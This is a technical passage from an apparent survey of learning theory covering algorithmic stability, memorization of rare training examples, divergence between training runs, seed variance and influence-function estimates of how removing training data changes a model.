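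The theorem is conditional on the early layers being stable, which it does not prove, and the constants are large. Suppose that the data is simple enough for some network to fit it with no weight matrix of norm above $B$. If the trained network has $D$ layers and layer $k$ has exactly rank one, the change $\varepsilon$ in the early layers grows to at most

$$\big(1 + 8B^{\,2D-k+1}\big)\,\varepsilon$$

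at the output, given enough examples. Take ten layers, $B = 2$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million. If the rank-one layer is the ninth, the output changes by at most 0.03. If it is the second, the bound is 4.2, which is vacuous for labels of 1 and $-1$.

The assumption of an exact fit fails for a transformer language model whether or not it is trained with Adam. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so the model cannot give probability 1 to every next word in its corpus, and its training loss stays well above zero.

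## Whether accurate learning requires memorizing single examples

Image classifiers, unlike language models, often fit their training data exactly, and can do so even when the labels are meaningless. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every photograph in CIFAR-10 a random label from its ten classes and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.8% on new ones, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training photographs and 86% on new ones.

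### What fitting random labels rules out

By the identity derived earlier, the expected generalization gap equals the average increase in an example's loss when another example replaces it in training. A network that perfectly fits random labels from ten classes has an error of 0 on its training data and 0.9 on new data, so the average increase is 0.9. The uniform stability constant $\beta$ bounds the largest such increase over all datasets, including those with random labels, so $\beta \ge 0.9$. Because $\beta$ does not depend on which dataset is used for training, a network trained on true labels has the same poor value.

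As noted earlier, uniform stability is useless for classifiers under 0–1 loss. A smoother loss can avoid this problem, but not when the network fits random labels. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, a network that confidently fits random labels from ten classes has a training loss near 0. No model can average below $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on new random labels, so $\beta$ is at least about 2.3.

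The experiment also shows that a typical example in a dataset can have a large effect, whereas one exceptional dataset is enough to make a classifier's $\beta$ equal to 1 under 0–1 loss.

| Notion of stability | What a perfect fit to random labels in ten classes implies |
|---|---|
| Uniform | $\beta \ge 0.9$ |
| Parameter | $\alpha \ge 0.9/L$, for a smoothed 0–1 loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights |
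| On-average, and hypothesis stability at the replaced example | $\beta \ge 0.9$ on randomly labelled data, no limit on real data |
| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ | $\delta \ge 0.9 - \varepsilon$ on randomly labelled data, no limit on real data |
| Hypothesis stability at new examples | No limit on either |
| Error stability | No limit on either |

On the true labels, the gap of 14 percentage points means that Inception's on-average stability is about 0.14. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about complexity, that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though its model class is not simple.

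The argument applies only to training procedures that can fit random labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier, failed to fit them when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay. The networks that succeeded needed several passes through the data, so the experiment does not show how stable a language model is after a single pass. The experiment is also consistent with the bounds for gradient descent. A run that met the conditions for the previous section's bound of 0.13 could not fit random labels, because its training loss could be at most 0.13 below its loss on new data.

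### Feldman's argument from rare examples

The random-label experiment shows that networks can memorize arbitrary labels. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on many natural datasets an accurate learner has to. He gives each training example a memorization score,

$$\text{mem}_i = \mathbb{P}_r[A(S)\text{ is right on }x_i] - \mathbb{P}_r[A(S^{\setminus i})\text{ is right on }x_i],$$

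where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$ and the probabilities are over training noise. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it trained on it. Averaged over examples and datasets, the score equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a negligible difference due to training on one example fewer.

The argument has six steps:

1. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species seen from one angle, and many of them are rare.
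2. A training set of $n$ examples therefore contains exactly one example from each of many subpopulations. These examples are called singletons.
3. If the other examples give no clue to a singleton's label, the learner can do well on that subpopulation only by fitting the singleton.
4. Fitting it helps if the subpopulation makes up around $1/n$ of the data, and is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer.
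5. One example does not reveal how common its subpopulation is, so a near-optimal learner has to fit useful and useless singletons alike.
6. A label that the learner fits but could not have predicted has a high memorization score by definition.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images in ten classes, drawn from subpopulations with these invented frequencies:

| Kind of subpopulation | Share of data | Number | Frequency of each | Expected singletons |
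|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 100 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Atypical | 20% | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 736 |
| Outlier | 10% | 10 million | 0.00000001 | 1,000 |

A learner that fits every training example makes errors only on subpopulations missing from its training data, where it guesses. Its error on new images is 15.6%. If it does not fit singletons and guesses on their subpopulations too, its error rises to 22.2%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 736 atypical singletons. Skipping only the 1,000 outliers would add less than 0.001 percentage points, but the learner cannot identify them.

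When the learner fits everything, every singleton has a score of 0.9, because the learner is always right about a singleton it trained on and has a one-in-ten chance of being right otherwise. Singletons are 17% of the data, and the average score over all examples is 0.156, which matches the gap. The learner that doesn't fit singletons has a smaller gap, 6.6 points, but a higher error. It is also still unstable, because removing one of a subpopulation's two examples makes the other a singleton, which the learner then doesn't fit.

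Feldman's theorem covers any mixture of frequencies:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons not fitted}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, $\tau_1$ is $0.42/n$. Feldman also considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of 15%.

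The same reasoning can apply to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, fitting it is still best, so a near-optimal learner will occasionally memorize a wrong label. This reasoning does not apply to a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation, because the other examples there reveal the correct one.

Uniform stability limits every memorization score, so in this setting it conflicts with accuracy. Feldman calculates the effect of capping every score at 0.5 when there are ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The cap adds 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If a dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the cap therefore adds more than twice as much error for the smaller group. Private training limits memorization in this way, and a later section covers the resulting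 loss of accuracy.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Measuring these scores by leaving out one example at a time takes too many training runs, about 5 million for 50,000 examples if each estimate is to have a standard deviation of 0.1. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained models on random subsets, as in the language-model experiment described earlier. Each subset contained 70% of the data, and a few thousand models were enough to score every example. With 4,000 models, the standard error is at most about 0.035 under their error bound.

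About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. As a group, the memorized images were only slightly more useful than random ones.

Pairs of related images provide better evidence for the theory. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images with a score of at least 0.25 that also raised the chance of a correct answer on some test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

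| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in the pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images that depend on only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on one training image, as the theory predicts, and the two images usually look alike. Some pairs reflect how people collected the data. The effect exceeded 0.4 in fewer than a fifth of the pairs, and the images in those pairs were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. On ImageNet, the pairs involve less than 3% of the test images, so they have limited importance for overall accuracy.

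### How far the effect of one example spreads

A training example can have a high memorization score even if the learning algorithm is very stable on other inputs. In the invented example, removing one atypical singleton raises the error on its own subpopulation from 0 to 0.9 but raises the overall error by only 0.00009, so hypothesis stability at new examples can be excellent. On-average stability can also be good if few examples have high scores, but in CIFAR-100 over a third of the training images scored at least 0.25.

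Feldman and Zhang measured how concentrated the effects are by retraining on CIFAR-100 without the training images in the pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. On the other 9,112 test images it fell by less than 0.2 points.

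The effects were large but regular, more like the steep straight line $f_1$ from the earlier section than the ripple $f_2$. Accuracy fell mainly where we would expect from the measured influences of single images. If a photograph is the only one of its kind in the training set, we can reasonably predict that a network trained without it will often fail on that kind.

Measuring the influences took 4,000 training runs. Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data, keeping its internal representation of each image, and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 memorized images instead of 18,099. The representation came from a network that had already trained on every image, and it placed memorized images close to others of their class. Estimating the effect of missing data by retraining only the last layer could miss most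 memorization in the same way.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of features. If so, removing one of these examples could affect test examples that do not closely resemble it, and the affected inputs would be harder to find. Even an effect limited to similar inputs can matter a great deal, because someone who asks how a model would behave without a document often wants to know what it would say about that document's subject.

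### What the theory assumes

Feldman's lower bound depends on subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$. If the atypical images in the invented example were all as rare as the outliers, there would be 3,000 singletons, but leaving them unfitted would lower accuracy by less than 0.003 percentage points. More data can also make fitting singletons less important. With 100,000 images, each atypical subpopulation would appear about ten times, and only about one of the 2,000 would still be a singleton. If the frequencies have a long tail, as under Zipf's law, however, a larger dataset can bring rarer subpopulations close to the new, smaller $1/n$.

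Researchers have documented long tails in several image datasets by labelling finer categories. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, still describes it as unclear whether the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Results on MNIST show that memorization can matter little when the images vary little and each class has many examples.

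Feldman also assumes that a learner's answer on a singleton tends to match its answers on the rest of the subpopulation. Without this assumption, a learner could in principle give wrong answers on exactly its training photographs and do just as well on new ones, because a new photograph almost never repeats a training photograph exactly. The weaker this coupling is, the less leaving singletons unfitted increases the error on new photographs. Feldman proves coupling for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions and argues that deep networks probably have it as well.

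Arpit and colleagues concluded in 2017 that memorization is unnecessary, because some regularization techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on true ones. Feldman points out that almost all of those networks fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly but were at most 78% accurate on new data. By the identity, their average memorization score was above 0.2. Two of the techniques gave slightly lower training accuracy, around 97%. With these two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new data.

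### Storing details that do not matter

A label contains only a few bits of information. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on some tasks a near-optimal model must also store much of the information in its singletons beyond their labels, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their tasks, every example is a string of bits. Each subpopulation fixes some of the bits, say 100 out of 1,000, and each example fills in the others at random. The model must identify the subpopulation of a new string. Several examples from one subpopulation would show which bits are fixed, because the others would often differ between examples. A single example doesn't show this, so the model has to retain information about all 1,000 bits, although 900 are noise. Brown and colleagues trained logistic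 regression and neural network classifiers on such synthetic data. The researchers recovered on average over 97% of the singletons' bits using only the classifiers' answers to queries.

Another task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of $d$ random bits, and a training example shows the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point, together with the next bit. The test shows a beginning of some other length and asks for the next bit. The learner does not know where the test will stop, so any bit it has seen could be the answer. For a single string without noise, a learner whose error is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible must store at least

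$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1 - h(2\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits on average, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 430 of the roughly 500 bits that the learner sees.

These theorems apply even without a long tail. Having as many equally common subpopulations as examples is enough, and about 37% of the examples are then singletons. If there is enough data for every subpopulation to appear several times, the need to memorize weakens or disappears. The proofs also treat subpopulations as independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) continues this line of work and finds that memorization is necessary in some high-dimensional problems where only one training example is relevant.

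If a model stores the details of one training document, replacing that document with another must change the model. The theorems do not establish which of its answers would change, and the difference may appear only in answers to queries about the original document.

### Language models

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the long-tail theory on language tasks, but it estimated memorization with influence functions instead of retraining. Zhang and colleagues did use retraining, computing scores from their 400 small language models. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is Feldman's score with the share of correctly predicted tokens in place of the chance of a correct label.

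The average score should again match the gap between training and validation accuracy. On web pages, training accuracy was 44.2% and validation accuracy was 27.9%. The gap was similar on news and Wikipedia, so the average score was about 0.16 or 0.17. The models began to overfit around the fifth of their 60 passes over the training data, so these averages are probably much higher than for models trained for only a few passes.

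Tables, lists, multilingual documents and text in capitals tended to score highest. A soup recipe scored 0.58, and a news report about a student's suspension scored 0.28. The hardest documents had low scores because even the models trained on them could not predict them well. A low score can therefore mean that the model could predict the document without training on it or that it failed to learn it.

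Training the largest models hundreds of times is impractical. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an approximation that requires less computation, which compares the model's loss on a training string with its loss on unseen strings of similar frequency. The experiments drew their strings from a known distribution, but the distribution of real text is unknown. The earlier point about near-duplicates comes from *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, which measured the effect of every training example on every other in the fine-tuning of GPT-Neo. With 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-Neo is larger than the model Zhang and colleagues used.

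In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested whether a document's presence in the training data can be detected at a larger scale. They trained many models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on over 20 billion tokens of web text, and used them as references to guess whether a given document had been in another model's training data. In practical settings, this method ranked a random training document above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores for the two kinds of document followed bell curves of equal width, their means would be less than about 0.74 standard deviations apart. A typical document's presence is therefore hard to detect, although a few documents could still be easy to detect.

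Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus weakens memorization. They also inserted texts at different stages of training and found that the Hubble models can forget a text that no longer appears in the training data. Because these models do not fit every singleton, Feldman's theorem implies that they may be losing accuracy on rare subjects, not that they have high memorization scores. If developers recover that accuracy with larger models or more passes through the data, the theory predicts that the models will depend more on any document that is the only source for its subject.

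## How far training runs diverge after a tiny change

Replacing a training example can change a network in two ways. The network learns something different from the new example, which is the effect memorization scores measure. It also continues training from slightly different weights. If training amplifies small differences, the final network may give different answers on inputs unrelated to the example. To study this amplification on its own, researchers keep the data fixed and change the weights directly.

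### One bit in the initial weights

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every source of training noise fixed. They repeated the run after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, roughly from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate.

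Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks with the same seed, changing a single bit of one randomly chosen weight in each. On average, two of these networks gave different answers on 10.6% of the test images. The figure was 10.7% when initialization, data order, augmentation and hardware all varied, so sharing a seed barely reduced disagreement once a single bit differed.

The discussion of random seeds in an earlier section used $c$ for the correlation between two runs that share their random choices. These experiments allow a rough estimate of it. Let $V_{\text{all}}$ be the variance of the test loss when everything varies, and $V_{\text{bit}}$ the variance when only one bit does. The seed determines whatever share of the variance remains once $V_{\text{bit}}$ is taken out, so

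$$c \approx 1 - \frac{V_{\text{bit}}}{V_{\text{all}}}.$$

| Network and data | Standard deviation of loss, one bit | Standard deviation of loss, all noise | Disagreement, one bit | Disagreement, all noise | Implied $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.0068 | 0.0072 | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0060 | 0.0073 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 20.6% | 20.7% | 0.07 |
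| Small network, MNIST | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.30% | 0.56% | 0.75 |

The sampling error is large enough that $c$ could be zero for the first and third networks. Fixing the seed clearly kept the runs similar only on MNIST, where the network classifies 99% of the digits correctly. A small recurrent language model behaved like the larger image classifiers, with 17.7% disagreement after one-bit changes and 17.4% with all sources of noise.

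A one-bit change altered none of the linear models' test predictions, as expected from the two-copy proof for convex losses. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

### Perturbing a copy partway through training

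Frankle and colleagues studied in 2020 when in training this sensitivity ends, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues recount in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025). They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own batch order and augmentation. They then measured the loss barrier between the copies, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between their weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

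$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both copies ended in the same low-loss region, or basin. Copies made at the start of training ended with a barrier between them, but copies made after an early period of instability did not.

Two networks can behave identically even if there is a barrier between them. For example, the two-weight network from an earlier section predicts $uv$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give the same prediction and zero loss, but halfway between them both weights are 0 and the loss is 0.5. In larger networks, reordering the hidden units can also create a barrier without changing the predictions.

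Independent noise pushes the copies apart at every step, so Frankle and colleagues' method cannot isolate the response to one small difference. Kwok and colleagues therefore used a single perturbation:

1. Train a network up to step $t$.
2. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
3. Train both to the end with identical batches, augmentation and hardware behaviour.
4. Compare the distance between their weights, the loss barrier, the barrier after reordering the hidden units to match as well as possible, and the similarity of their internal representations.

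Perturbing a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier at the start of training by 0.01% of the size of its initial weights produced large barriers, as did changing a single weight. The same perturbations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, and copies with higher barriers also had less similar representations. The copies had therefore probably learned different functions, although a better way of matching the units might still reduce the barriers.

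Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar sensitive period on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$. It lasted about 2,500 steps for the VGG-16 network and between 100 and 500 steps for a 20-layer network. Perturbing VGG-16 in the first few steps produced no substantial barrier until training had passed step 2,500, so comparing the copies soon after the change would have missed the barrier.

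Summers and Dinneen kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let the noise vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the noise varied from the start. This seems to conflict with such a short sensitive period, but their noise continued until the end of training, and they measured the spread of accuracies, not barriers. Two networks in one basin can still differ on individual examples, and Kwok and colleagues found different representations even between copies with no barrier. A late change to the data may therefore leave the network in the same basin and still alter some of its answers.

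Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' observation that the distance between runs grew far more slowly than their non-convex proof allows.

### Architecture, warm-up and pre-training

The classifier became less sensitive when Kwok and colleagues made the network wider and shallower, used batches four times as large, or extended the warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) from 2% to 20% of training. Even the wider network with the longer warm-up developed barriers when perturbed at initialization.

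Adam and weight decay made training less stable. The two-copy bound would suggest the opposite for weight decay, which lowers that bound. Kwok and colleagues suspect that both methods lead training through regions of sharper curvature. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which combines the two, so their training may also be less stable, but this result comes from a small image classifier.

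Fine-tuning a pre-trained network is usually much more stable than training from random weights. Stability also depends on the tasks, and moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse. Longer pre-training made image classifiers more stable but sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pre-training developed the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. Very long pre-training may make a model brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

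The distance between weights was also a poor predictor of the barrier in these language models, although the two were closely related in the image classifiers. Someone who measured only parameter stability could easily misjudge how much fine-tuning had changed the model.

### From perturbed weights to changed data

If two runs differ in one image in a batch of 128, their weights after that step differ by $\eta/128$ times the difference between the two images' gradients. From then on, the runs resemble an experiment that perturbs the weights directly, except that training uses the differing image again on every pass through the data.

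Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights in two ways: with random noise, and with a gradient step that imitates such a change fairly closely. For the gradient step, they computed the gradient on a random batch and added a multiple of it to the weights, which amounts to one extra training step (ignoring momentum). The direction is therefore realistic, but the experimenters chose the size, and the step used a whole batch instead of one example. At the start of training both types produced large barriers, so the content of an early example may hardly affect whether the runs separate, although the direction of the perturbation does make a difference later in training.

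In a run with 200 passes, the first 0.5% of training is one full pass, so every example has affected the weights by the time the sensitivity drops. In a single pass over a text corpus, the model would have seen only 0.5% of the documents by then. If sensitivity fell as quickly in language-model pre-training, removing a typical document would affect the weights too late to send the model to a different basin. But Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning. The argument also requires the removed document's slot to stay in place with a weight of zero.

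### Datasets that differ in one image

Karp, Neyshabur and Mohri (2020) changed the training data in *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*. They submitted the paper to a conference, but Karp's publication list gives no venue for it, so it may never have passed peer review. They drew training sets of 15,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. For each set, they replaced one image and trained a 20-layer classifier on both versions for 100,000 steps, with the same initial weights and data order, on deterministic hardware. They repeated this for 40 pairs at each dataset size.

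To estimate uniform stability, they took the largest change in loss on any test image in any of the 40 pairs. This gives only a lower bound on $\beta$, because $\beta$ covers all possible datasets and inputs. They first checked the method on logistic regression, where the largest change in loss, the distance between the weights and the generalization gap all fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

The classifiers behaved differently. If $\beta$ were proportional to $1/n$, it would fall by 70% as the training set grew from 15,000 to 50,000 images. Karp and colleagues' fitted curves imply these changes instead:

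| Data and optimizer | Largest change in loss | Generalization gap | Accuracy on the line between the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no momentum | −10% | −19% | No drop |
| CIFAR-10, no momentum | No decrease | −44% | Slight drop |
| CIFAR-10, momentum 0.9 | −19% | −34% | Large drop |

The distance between the weights also did not shrink fast enough to explain generalization, and over some ranges it grew with more data. Karp and colleagues conclude that uniform stability of the cross-entropy loss may be too weak in practice to explain why these networks generalize, and that any stability that exists probably does not come from the weights being close. They expect a better theory to compare the functions that networks compute and to allow for one example sending training to a different basin. But the SVHN networks showed the same weakness within one basin, so Karp and colleagues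 suggest that theorists could study it in simpler, perhaps even convex, problems.

The experiment is harder to interpret because the replacement image came from the test set, so the largest change in loss could sometimes be on that image, which one network had memorized and the other had never seen. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the image's content from the effect of making any change to the run. Based on Summers and Dinneen's results, a one-bit change might have produced much of the same difference.

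This divergence is a serious problem for counterfactuals based on a single training run. If a meaningless change to the run would alter a classifier's label for a photograph as often as removing a training image does, then a different label after the removal is weak evidence of what the image contributed.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

Runs that diverge can still produce equally good networks. Jordan trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. With 64 passes through the data, its accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The most and least accurate runs were 1.4 points apart.

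Almost all of this spread came from the limited number of test images. Suppose that a run gets test image $i$ wrong with probability $\varepsilon_i$, and that its errors on different images are independent. The variance of its test error is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

where $n$ is now the number of test images. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured value. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would vary between runs by only 0.033 points. Seeds that did well on half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half.

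Training noise barely changes overall accuracy, but it can make the answer on a difficult image nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss. The networks labelled one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. They labelled both correctly in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. For two runs with different seeds, there is a 46% chance that exactly one labels the first image correctly.

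Even overall accuracy is not always stable. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large on a sentence-comparison task, the model's estimated accuracy on new data varied by 2.08 points between runs, ten times as much as for the smaller BERT-Base. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs varied in accuracy by 0.034 points on similar photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches. Training noise may therefore affect a model's behavior on unusual inputs more than its standard test results suggest.

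*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pre-training runs to the Pythia language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compares the runs' task performance, internal representations and parameter changes during training, and finds language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. This is reassuring for counterfactual questions about average effects on broad measurements, but not for questions about how a model would answer particular prompts.

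### Replacing end points with long-run averages

Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, redefine stability so that it no longer requires runs to end near each other. With a constant learning rate, the weights of a deep network often keep moving indefinitely, so the point at which someone stops training is arbitrary. Chandramoorthy and colleagues use the average loss over an endless run instead:

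$$\langle \ell_z\rangle_S = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(\theta_t, z).$$

Chandramoorthy and colleagues assume that the average loss exists and is the same for almost all initial weights. A learner has statistical algorithmic stability $\beta$ if replacing one training example changes this average by at most $\beta$ for every data point $z$. A learner can therefore be stable even if two runs move through completely different weights. They use the same argument as Bousquet and Elisseeff to derive a generalization bound for the average loss.

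They also prove that $\beta$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{L_D}{1-\lambda},$$

where $L_D$ limits how quickly the loss gradient changes with the input, and $\lambda$ is close to 1 if the loss takes a long time to forget its past values. The proof requires further assumptions about how the loss evolves, but a small example shows why slow forgetting is harmful. Suppose the loss on a sentence jumps between 0 and 1, with a 0.1 chance of switching at each step. Its long-run average is 0.5. If a replaced example raises the chance of jumping up from 0.1 to 0.101, the average rises to 0.502. If both chances start at 0.001 instead, the same increase of 0.001 doubles one of them, and the average rises to 0.67.

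To support their main assumption, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained the VGG-16 classifier from four different sets of initial weights. The weights followed very different paths, but the running averages of test accuracy converged to similar values. The researchers also found larger lower bounds on $\beta$ when they corrupted more of the training labels, which is consistent with those networks performing worse on new data.

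This form of stability helps answer counterfactual questions about averages but is of little use for questions about a released model. In the example above, the average moves by only 0.002, yet the loss when training stops is either 0 or 1. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training and release one set of weights. A language model trained in a single pass also never approaches the long-run limit. The assumption can fail at small learning rates too, where different initial weights may lead to different averages.

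Averaging predictions is a more practical way to get some of the same benefit. Summers and Dinneen trained a network with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell, then averaged the predictions of five snapshots from that single run. This cut the disagreement between repeated runs from 10.7% to 6.1%. Averaging 20 separately trained networks cut it to 2.0% but took 20 times as much training compute.

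### How many runs a small effect requires

Training noise also determines how much it costs to measure an average effect by retraining. Suppose the loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, and someone trains $R$ models on each of two datasets. The difference between the two average losses has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. For a shift of $\Delta$ to equal two standard errors,

$$R = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

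With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, this gives 3,200 runs per dataset, or 6,400 in total. With that many runs, a true shift of 0.001 would pass the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 6,500 runs per dataset.

Sharing seeds between the two datasets multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-c$. If replacing an example disturbs training about as much as a one-bit change does, $c$ is 0.11 for ResNet-14, which would reduce 3,200 runs to about 2,850, and 0.75 for MNIST, which would reduce them to 800. Sharing seeds therefore saves fewer runs when training amplifies small changes more strongly.

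The noise level matters even more, because $R$ grows with its square. Summers and Dinneen's measured value of 0.0072 would require about 415 runs per dataset. But that value is for the average loss over 10,000 test images, and the loss on a single example can vary much more. If the measurement is a yes-or-no answer, and the models from about half of the runs answer yes, $\sigma$ is 0.5. Detecting a shift of ten percentage points then takes 200 runs per dataset, and detecting a shift of one point takes 20,000.

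## Experiments that predict the effect of removing data

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers have looked for ways to use a single training run to estimate the effect of removing data. Most of these methods approximate the influence function, the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weights on the training examples.

### The influence function for a convex loss

Suppose that training finds the weights $\theta(w)$ that minimize the sum of the losses, each multiplied by its data weight. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

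$$\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\nabla\ell(\theta(w); z_j) = 0.$$

If $w_i$ changes slightly, the minimizer has to move so that this equation still holds. Differentiate both sides with respect to $w_i$ at the actual dataset, where every data weight is 1:

$$\nabla\ell(\theta; z_i) + nH\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_i} = 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the loss is strongly convex, $H$ has an inverse. Solving for $\partial\theta/\partial w_i$ and applying the chain rule to $f(w) = \phi(\theta(w))$ gives the influence function:

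$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta; z_i)$ measures how strongly example $i$ pulls on the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, and $\nabla\phi$ converts that change into a change in the measurement. Removing the example lowers $w_i$ by 1, so the predicted change in $f$ is the negative of this derivative.

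Even for a convex loss, the linear formula becomes less accurate as the removed group grows. For example, the mean $\theta$ of 100 numbers minimizes their average loss when the loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, which gives $H = 1$. If the mean is 0.5 and we remove a number equal to 1, the formula predicts a change of $-0.005$, and the true change is $-0.00505$. If we remove 20 numbers equal to 1, it predicts $-0.1$, but the true change is $-0.125$.

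### Where the derivation fails for a large network

The derivation assumes the gradient is zero, but developers usually stop training a large network before it reaches a minimum. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0, each example pulls the weight towards that example's value, and the values average 0. Removing an example shifts the minimum slightly. If each step covers 0.1% of the remaining distance to the minimum, 100 steps cover only 9.5% of the shift. The formula predicts the whole shift, which is about ten times the actual change.

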